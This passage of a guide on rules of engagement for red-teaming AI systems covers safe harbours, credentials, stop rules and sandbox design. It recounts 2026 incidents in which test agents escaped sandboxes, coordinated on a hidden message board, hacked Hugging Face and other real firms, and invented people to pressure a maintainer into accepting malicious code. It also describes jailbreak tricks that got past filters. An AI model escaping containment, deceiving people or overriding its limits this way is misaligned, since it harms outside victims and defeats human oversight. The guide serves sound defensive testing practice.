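Similarly, the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems covers acts "without right", which include those that neither the owner nor another right holder has authorised. In all three places, a tester with permission under computer-crime law can still breach a contract or a privacy law.

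### What safe harbours cover in 2026

A researcher with no contract depends on a safe harbour, usually a company's promise not to take action over good-faith testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspension, which can also end a research project. A brief on the same work from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection at the time.

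In January, HackerOne (2026), a platform through which outsiders report flaws to companies, launched a standard safe harbour text for AI research, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass technical protections, and to waive terms of service that would hinder their research. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will help make known that the research was done in good faith.

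HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version doesn't add any system to the list of permitted targets, and the statement contains no express promise to keep a researcher's account open.

The leading developers' own programmes leave out much of what AI researchers do. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to sue over research on its websites and infrastructure, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email and pays selected participants up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of certain safeguards. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety flaws in March. It accepts prompt injection attacks on agents if they work at least half the time. A leak like the retailer's, at 3% of conversations, would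 fall far below that threshold. The bounty also excludes ordinary jailbreaks, some of which are covered by private campaigns, such as one on biological risks whose participants sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Another weakness is that the company often decides who acted in good faith. Anthropic, for example, reserves that judgement for itself. HackerOne advises against this and recommends that both sides look to common research practice when they disagree. HackerOne's approach is better for researchers, who otherwise can't know whether they are protected until after they have relied on that protection.

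A company's safe harbour does not bind third parties. GitHub warns researchers of this, and OpenAI requires anyone testing connections between its agents and outside tools to follow the outside companies' terms. The retailer can still protect people who find flaws in its own chat window. It could use *Safe Harbor*, a free clause from the disclose.io project, which authorises research done under a company's policy and also covers accidental, good-faith breaches of that policy.

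### Live systems, personal data and dangerous outputs

Scarfone and colleagues suggest testing on duplicates of live systems. The retailer could connect a copy of the agent to a database of invented customers, so the six addresses in the earlier example would have belonged to nobody. If some part of the system exists only in the live version, such as the login service, the retailer can add a few invented customers to the real database and allow attacks only on those. This is riskier because the agent may return a real customer's record by mistake.

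The results also need protection, because an attacker could reuse any working attacks they contain. Scarfone and colleagues recommend encrypting such material, keeping it apart from everyday networks and limiting who can open it. In an AI test, the model's answers may themselves be dangerous, for example if a version without refusals has explained how to grow a pathogen. The essay *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* suggests keeping exact prompts and outputs in a restricted annex and giving other readers a sanitised version. The parties should also agree which AI tools may grade the transcripts, since sending a dangerous answer to another company's model gives that company a copy.

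Sorting material by sensitivity helps only if nobody makes a mistake. METR (2026), the evaluation organisation, sorts its data into four levels, from published results to developers' trade secrets. In May it accidentally exposed a way to query a database that was supposed to hold no sensitive model data, and then found that somebody had put some there. An independent researcher reported the vulnerability. Attackers had also probed it in passing, but METR found no sign that they got in. It has since moved its public applications to separate infrastructure, which is a better safeguard than labels alone because a mistake in one of those applications can't expose internal data.

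### Custody of accounts and credentials

METR also had an API key stolen in March. An API key is a kind of password that lets a program use a model at the account holder's expense. The key was on a personal rented server where one of METR's researchers was running AI agents behind a login page. The researcher had built the application largely with AI-generated code, and a flaw in it turned off the login without warning, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got the key by asking an agent for it.

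Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits. METR didn't notice because large tests often produce heavy traffic and strange errors. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to raise concern, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

The stolen key gave access only to public models, because METR keeps keys to unreleased models, and to models without their usual safeguards, behind stricter barriers. The damage could have been much worse if the thief had obtained a key to a model that no longer refused dangerous requests.

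Afterwards, METR tightened its rules on putting credentials on outside machines, added spending alerts where it could and shortened the life of its credentials. The retailer's rules can similarly require that each tester have a separate key that expires when the test ends and stays on approved machines, and that a named person compare each day's use with the plan. The contractor should also ask the developer for a spending limit before accepting a key, especially if the credits are free.

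### Testers' welfare and emergency contacts

Sinha and colleagues compare the risks to red teamers with those facing content moderators, who may spend their days reading about abuse or suicide. They recommend limiting testers' exposure to such material and offering recovery services afterwards. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* adds informed consent and fair pay. Consent means little if testers can lose their jobs for refusing, so the rules should let them decline a subject without losing pay. Even in the retailer's modest test, someone has to play the man hunting for his former partner, and testers should be free to refuse that role.

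The 2008 template calls for a quick-reference contact list, and Scarfone and colleagues recommend naming alternates as well as primary contacts. For an AI system, the list should include someone at the developer and someone who can be reached at night to revoke the agent's access to the database. The retailer should call every number before the test begins. A security team that knows which accounts the testers use can quickly tell whether a strange conversation comes from the contractor or from a real intruder.

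### Stopping, and what follows a severe finding

The template requires criteria for halting a test and a process for resuming it. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* also asks institutions to name the person who has authority to stop. Naming only one person is risky, because that person may be asleep or under pressure to meet the launch date. The retailer's stop rule could read:

> Any tester, and anyone on the contact list, may halt the test by telephone or message without giving a reason. The test lead must halt it if logging fails, a real order changes, a reply contains a real person's data, a tester or the agent reaches a system outside Annex A, or a genuine attacker appears. Halting means revoking the test keys and preserving the logs. Only the head of security may restart the test, in writing, after recording the cause.

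Many people can stop this test but only one can restart it, because a delay in stopping could expose a customer, while an unnecessary halt wastes a few hours. A halt need not cover the whole test, and Scarfone and colleagues note that organisations often suspend only the activities that involve the affected systems.

A tester who has found something serious will naturally want to see how far it goes. Anthropic's policy for outside researchers forbids exploiting a flaw beyond the minimum needed to prove that it exists, or keeping any data obtained through it. This is sensible for an ordinary bug, but the retailer also needs a failure rate, which takes hundreds of attempts to measure. It can get one safely by moving the measurement to the copy:

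A tester who confirms a severe flaw must save the evidence, tell the test lead within one hour and stop pursuing the flaw on any live system. The tester may not open further records, keep a real person's data or use the flaw to reach another system. With the test lead's written agreement, the tester may measure the flaw on the isolated copy, using invented data.

The parties should define "severe" in advance. For the retailer, it could mean any disclosure of a real person's data, any change to a real order, or an attack likely to work on the developer's other customers. The same document should state who may publish the results.

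### When the system under test can act

Written limits have to cover the AI agent as well as the human testers, and the test environment has to enforce them. A human tester can lose a contract for breaking the rules, but an agent may ignore its instructions, particularly when testers are trying to make it do so. It can also cause harm that no tester intended. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

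For the retailer, the test network would allow only connections on an approved list. The agent's database key would give access only to invented records. Imitation email and courier services would record the agent's messages without delivering them. Fixed limits on requests, spending and running time would stop a run automatically, since an agent can do a great deal before anyone reads an alert. The off switch must be inaccessible to the agent and must also stop any other programs the agent has started.

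These controls can fail in the same way as METR's login page, which let everyone in when it broke. A safer design blocks everything when a control fails, and the team should test it before letting the agent loose:

> Every limit in these rules applies to the testers, the agent under test and any automated attacker. An instruction in a prompt does not count as a control. Before the first run, the test lead must try to reach a forbidden system from inside the test environment and record that the attempt failed.

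Security specialists also see a need for better controls on agents. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders to rank possible projects. Permission frameworks for AI agents ranked third in importance, and specifications for top-tier red teaming ranked second in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell red teaming or agent monitoring, so the ranking is only modest evidence, though the case for technical limits doesn't depend on it.

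Imitation services make a test less realistic. A fake courier may accept an instruction that the real one would reject, or the other way round. If the retailer needs to know how the two systems behave together, it has to ask the courier to take part.

### Do the rules blunt the test?

Real attackers are not bound by rules of engagement, so they can work at any hour, deceive staff and go through a supplier. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that assessors also often face time limits that attackers do not. A test that excludes the easiest way in may produce a reassuring result that is only weak evidence of security.

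Rules that restrict the consequences of attacks, and not the methods, let testers search widely for flaws. A ban on obtaining real addresses barely limits the retailer's test, because obtaining an invented address proves the same flaw. A ban on role-play or on messages in other languages would be a bad rule, because it would protect nobody and rule out attacks that a stranger could try.

That freedom helps less when testers can't try a realistic route of attack because it would be unsafe or they lack consent. If the contractor may not telephone the retailer's staff or touch the courier's system, finding no flaws elsewhere doesn't show whether those routes are secure. The final report should list them as untested, and the retailer may need to examine them separately.

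Advance notice can also distort a test. Scarfone and colleagues suggest occasional unannounced tests because administrators sometimes tighten their settings for an assessment and loosen them afterwards. Senior managers must still know about these tests and approve them. The rules must also ensure that when security staff notice the attack, someone can tell them it is a test before they report a break-in to outsiders.

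## When tests reached real people and companies in 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents in three test programmes attacked real people and companies that had no part in the tests. OpenAI ran one programme, the contractor Irregular hosted another for Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the third. In all three, the testers were measuring how well models can hack, so they had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. They relied instead on a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and on instructions about what to attack.

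### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents had permission to attack practice targets inside the sandbox. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a service on OpenAI's network, and that service could reach the internet.

The set-up gave the agents no good way to abandon a task. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents improvised a message board inside the software service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

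In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July.

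The decision in June is partly excusable, because a hacking test should look like hacking and the activity that responders traced was inside OpenAI's own network. The restart is harder to defend, because OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over a system outside their sandbox. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the significance of the message board.

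By 8 July, agents had regained internet access. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, because they expected to find answers to their test there. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counts about 1,200 agents that used the unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI realised that its model was responsible. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after the announcement, and the public on 21 July.

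OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but a human team and a security tool had detected trouble weeks earlier, and OpenAI had no rule requiring anyone to halt the test in response.

### Anthropic and Irregular

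OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In the tests it examined, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information in an invented company's systems. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look. But the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

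Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them. In four runs, the model attacked a real company with the same name as the test's invented target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on. In another run, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. In the sixth, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

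Nobody had noticed the incidents, although the earliest dated from April. Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, then notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. The two victims it could reach had not detected the attacks either.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the incidents were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and hacking-test logs are normally full of suspicious activity. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs. With six bad runs in 141,006, a random 1% sample has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99^6) of including at least one, and a 10% sample would miss all six slightly more than half the time.

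A wider search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four cases, all in tests built by the same partner, Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In Irregular's environment, one of OpenAI's models also mistook a real website for the invented target and attacked it. When several developers share a contractor, one faulty set-up can affect all of them.

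Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, it also blamed the models for reckless behaviour and for explaining away evidence that their targets were real. The later account is more convincing because one model kept attacking a company it had identified as real.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes.

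### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. The agents had permission to attack a simulated network. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model took part, the prompt listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. The prompt did not specify what they were allowed to do on the internet.

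AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

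AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI responded much better than the other two organisations once an alarm went off, but the alarm came late because nobody was watching the agents as they worked.

AISI gives several causes. The agents were persistent and the task was hard. Some prompts contained mistakes that led agents to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training. It also admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. The faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved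 even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

About one run in 12 went wrong at AISI, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. The gap is weak evidence about the models, because Anthropic's total covers many kinds of test, while AISI's covers one hard task with an open connection.

### Which rules failed

| Rule | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
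|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | No direct internet access, but a shared service offered a way out | Internet on by mistake; invented company shared a real one's name | Internet on by design, with too few limits on its use |
| Instruction | Many tasks that no model had solved, and no safe way to give up | False statement that there was no internet access; no limits on where to look | Targets named, but no rules for using the internet; some faulty prompts |
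| Monitoring | Reasoning monitors existed but did not cover these tests | Mostly samples, checked after the runs | General security monitoring, not designed for the test |
| Stop rule | Staff let the run continue in June; tests resumed on 7 July | No alarm, so nobody stopped a run | Worked within an hour of the alarm |
| Contractor handover | None: an internal test | Misunderstanding over internet access | OpenAI learned of its model's part six days after containment |

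A connection check before the first run would have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environment, but it would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, where the agents used previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's best chance to prevent the breach was to stop the run in June.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards. Sandboxes have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should confirm that each task can be solved. During the test, a monitor follows the model's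 reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of scope.

Prompts now have to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has left the connection open, an instruction still applies, but a description is false and may lead the model to treat real websites as part of the exercise.

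OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June run had continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI also paused some training to strengthen its security, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

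The new rule may already have failed once. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state's complaint alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for two hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, the automatic shutdown OpenAI is working towards matters more than faster alerts.

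AISI now requires a reason for any internet access. It is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Irregular plans to document every set-up with its customers and to check invented names before each run, because someone may register a matching domain after an earlier check. The retailer can avoid that problem by giving its invented customers email addresses that end in .example or .test, which nobody can register. OpenAI has promised to review its terms for outside testers, including how they agree on internet access and stopping conditions.

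OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside investigators very different terms. METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the June alert. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the incident period and access to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic's terms are better because the decisions that lead to an incident often come well before it.

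The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases. Those researchers would need employees who feel free to talk to them. In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* relayed a report that OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three had been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood. OpenAI says they broke its procedures. Even if they did, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an investigator without written permission.

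### Should these tests have internet access?

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may understate the danger after release. Anthropic will consider an exception for an unreleased model if both it and the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. But in August, fifteen state attorneys general called on OpenAI to halt its internal cyber evaluations immediately, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

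The escape at OpenAI showed that cutting the connection is not enough by itself. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

Offline testing still seems the right default. AISI opened the connection largely so that agents could fetch tools, and testers can often copy those tools into the sandbox beforehand. Using a fixed copy would also avoid the live service through which OpenAI's agents got out. Some tests would become less realistic, and a tester who can't accept that should have to justify the connection, limit what it can reach and have someone watching who can end the run. A long halt to all such tests would be a mistake, because developers would then have to release models without knowing how well those models can hack.

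Testers can also keep more safeguards on. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. A test of hacking skill doesn't require removing every instruction to stay within bounds. Keeping these safeguards might change the measured result a little, so testers would have to check.

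### Who answers for harm done by the test

Computer-crime law fits these accidents poorly, because the main US offence requires intent and the UK one requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI's engineers intended the agents to break into practice targets, not Hugging Face.

The agents' reasoning complicates the question of intent. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused, but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. A person who did that would struggle to deny intent, but prosecutors can't charge an agent, and it is unclear whether a court would attribute its reasoning to the company. A prosecutor could more easily argue that employees intended the access if they learned that agents were inside a stranger's system and let the run continue.

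Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, fits better because it doesn't require intent. It depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI called the breach unprecedented, while the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had the better argument in early May, but after the alert in June and the takeover found in July, California's is stronger, at least on the claim that agents might get out again.

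Every public incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. AISI began its evaluation with an open connection on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That looks careless in hindsight, but a negligence claim generally requires actual damage, and AISI has found none. A tester that repeats the mistake now will also have to explain why it ignored the practices Anthropic and AISI have published.

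The contractor's share of the responsibility is harder to settle. Irregular chose the company name and ran an environment with an open connection. Anthropic supplied models without their usual safeguards, told them something false and did not verify the environment. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible approach but not an admission of legal liability.

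In US law, a company that hires an independent contractor is liable for its own negligence but usually not for the contractor's, with exceptions for especially dangerous work. Victims could therefore sue both companies, which would then argue over what each had promised about the connection. The retailer and its contractor can avoid much of that argument if their contract names the person who checks the connection before the test starts.

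Public authorities have been quicker than Hugging Face, the best-known victim, to act against OpenAI. In the joint announcement that OpenAI (2026) published in July, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. In August, the 15 attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records. Alabama issued a subpoena that month. By the start of October, California had issued one too, and the Federal Trade Commission was conducting an industry-wide inquiry, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Delaware then issued its own subpoena, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

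OpenAI faces two lawsuits over the breach. A public interest law group sued in September, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says that suit has no merit. On 16 November, California became the first state to sue over the attacks. It alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community. California also says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though the company had made only 27 cases public. No court has ruled on these claims.

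Consumer protection law normally concerns what a company sells, and OpenAI never sold the model that led the attack. California gets around this partly by alleging that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests. In its nuisance claim, which doesn't depend on a sale, California argues that unsafe testing's danger to businesses and internet users outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

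OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This defense may persuade a judge that OpenAI was no worse than its rivals, but it also suggests OpenAI should have expected the problem. California's attorney general said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

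The fines may matter less than the changes California wants the court to order. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total $400,000, although a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An order on how OpenAI must contain and monitor its tests could cost the company far more than the fines, and would give other developers their first court-made standard for running such tests.

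## From finding to release decision: recording, rating, fixing and accepting flaws

The contractor who got another customer's address in 6 of 200 conversations has to write this up so that someone who wasn't there can repeat it, judge how serious it is and decide what to do before the launch on 1 March. A usable record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the address leak |
|---|---|
| Version | The 10 February build, with the exact model version and the company hosting it |
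| Configuration | Standing instructions attached; order and address lookup on; no memory between chats; all filters on |
| Full interaction | All 200 conversations, including the failures, with the log of database lookups |
| Attempts and successes | 6 leaks in 200 conversations; the story about collecting a wife's parcel worked 4 times in 40 |
| Expected behaviour | The agent gives an address only to the logged-in customer it belongs to |
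| Who is affected | Every customer with an address on file, above all anyone hiding from someone |
| Status | Confirmed: a second tester repeated the leak |

Language models make things up, so the agent could invent a plausible address, which would be a fault but not a leak. Only the database log shows whether the agent opened a real record. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a bug-hunting test with a similar rule, in which a program crash counts only as a lead until someone has reproducible evidence of a security effect.

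Testers should record the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. In OpenAI's exercises on simulated networks, GPT-5.5 passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials, so a pass could mean anything from one success to 16. For UK AISI's 32-step attack exercise, the card reports one success in ten attempts, which is much more useful. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate describes one session and may not be reproducible, so testers should repeat the whole run.

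Testers don't always get the version that customers will use. The nonprofit SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the one OpenAI deployed, and planned to repeat its tests on the deployed model. The record of findings should separate observations from guesses, because lawyers may later use it as evidence of what the retailer knew.

### Rating severity

The severity of a flaw depends on how much harm a successful attack does, how likely an attempt is to succeed, how easy the attack is and how many people it can reach. Security teams usually rate software bugs from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The rater picks from fixed options for each factor, such as whether the attack works over the internet and how badly it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data.

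Under CVSS version 3.1, the address leak scores 7.5 if the rater calls the loss of confidentiality high and 5.3 if low. If the rater also calls the attack complex because it doesn't always work, the scores drop to 5.9 and 3.7. The same leak can rate as low, medium or high, yet no score changes when retraining cuts the leak rate from 3% to 0.2%, because CVSS has no entry for a success rate. A chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen could score zero, since the attack steals no data, alters nothing and leaves the system running. Version 4.0 lets raters record effects on human safety, but still not a success rate.

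Scoring flaws one at a time can also understate the risk they pose together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought an attacker couldn't exploit them. It then combined them with a prompt injection attack and about half the time could take over the agent's session, including access to any websites where the user had logged in.

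Testers often measure how easy a model is to jailbreak by the time an expert needs to do it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Ease also depends on the subject of the request, so a single score for a whole model would be nearly meaningless. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives jailbreak times for one model of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests.

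OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) offers a scale for dangerous capabilities. It tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. The retailer's leak would not register, because people talked shop staff into giving out addresses long before AI. The retailer needs its own scale, and could rate the leak as follows:

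1. *Harm.* Most customers would be annoyed, but a woman hiding from a violent former partner could be attacked. The retailer should rate the worst harm it can realistically expect, which is severe.
2. *Likelihood.* An attacker will reuse whatever works, so the relevant rate is the parcel story's 10%, not the 3% average. If attempts are independent, seven conversations give a 52% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.9^7).
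3. *Ease.* The attacker needs the victim's name and email address but no technical skill. At five minutes each, seven conversations take 35 minutes.
4. *Reach.* The attack exposes one person at a time, but it could be any customer. Other companies using the same model may have the same weakness.
5. *Overall.* A severe harm that a stranger can cause in under an hour is critical, and should block the launch.

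Suppose retraining then cuts the rate to 0.2% for every story the contractor tries. An attacker now needs 347 conversations for an even chance of a leak, or about 29 hours by hand. That is still within the scope's two-day limit for the attacker, and a script would be much faster. The rating should therefore fall only from critical to high. A retailer that averaged the four scores might rate the leak as moderate, because the low likelihood would partly offset the harm.

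### Remedies and what they cost

Only the developer can retrain the model, and doing so takes computing power and staff time. Training the model to refuse more strangers may also make it refuse real customers, and the developer may not notice this if it tests only the attacks.

Filters are quicker to add. In 2025, Anthropic tested filters called constitutional classifiers on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The filters increased computing by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or 3,800 more refusals a day for a service handling a million such requests daily.

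A filter can block the tested example and miss the rest of its class. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers got past early filters by adding a false note that a human had reviewed the text. Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also encoded harmful conversations so that the filters couldn't recognise them. Anthropic responded by rebuilding the design to deal with the whole class of attack. Rebuilding takes more work than patching, but is better when attackers can easily vary the trick. A filter can also block too much. If the retailer's filter stops every address, customers can't check where their own orders are going.

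Developers can also remove dangerous material before training. The Chinese developer Moonshot did this in October 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Other people can strip the filters from such a model, as The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains. NIST reported that the safeguards on the earlier Kimi K3 had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking in US and UK tests.

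Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts to hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It therefore failed twice as often. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, which probably explain much of its remaining hacking ability. The cuts also give defenders a weaker tool for testing their own software. They seem worth making, but K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor even with them.

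For the retailer, removing tools or permissions is the surest remedy, but limiting the agent to the logged-in customer's records takes two months. Turning off address lookup might take an afternoon, though customers would then have to check addresses on their account page. This fails if the agent can still get addresses another way, for example from an order record that contains the delivery address. UK AISI found similar gaps in OpenAI's products, where harmful content could enter or leave without passing through moderation.

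A developer can also restrict who uses a model. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives authorised security researchers access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer risky requests. Vetting users takes work and excludes some honest people. It also doesn't stop someone who steals a key from using the access it grants, as METR's experience in March showed.

Delay gives people time to apply the other remedies. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. It also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The training pause after the Hugging Face breach had lasted two weeks for some work, and OpenAI restarted one large run only on 28 August. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI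 agents hacked startup*, OpenAI's Amelia Glaese says staff can't continue their work until the training runs meet the new requirements.

A developer can easily withdraw a model that nobody outside the company depends on. OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026). Withdrawing a live model stops every product built on it. The US government disabled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 over jailbreaks and lifted the controls on 1 July, Forkast reported. A retailer using Fable 5 would have had to close its chat or switch to a model it hadn't tested. Developers can hardly withdraw open-weight models, because they can't delete other people's copies.

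### Testing the fix

After the developer reports a fix, the contractor should repeat the original attack at least as many times as before. If the leak rate were still 3%, the chance of seeing no leaks in 200 conversations would be only 0.2% (0.97^200), so a run without leaks is strong evidence of improvement. But by the rule of three, it shows only that the rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

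The contractor also needs to know whether the fix covers the whole class of attack. To test this, the contractor can give the developer half of the successful variations and keep the other half for the retest. If the withheld attacks still work, the fix covers little beyond the examples the developer saw. The contractor can then use a separate set of ordinary customer questions to check whether the agent has become less useful.

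A *regression test* reruns old attacks on every new version, because a later change can bring back a flaw that was fixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes such tests on GPT-6 Astra, together with new automated attacks. The new attacks are essential because a model trained to resist the stored attacks will eventually pass those tests even if it has other flaws.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, acts against it and tests again. It has also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Yet the security company Penligent notes from the same card that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.6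 with a known unfixed flaw, even though it had dealt with every example reported before release.

### How fast developers fixed reported flaws

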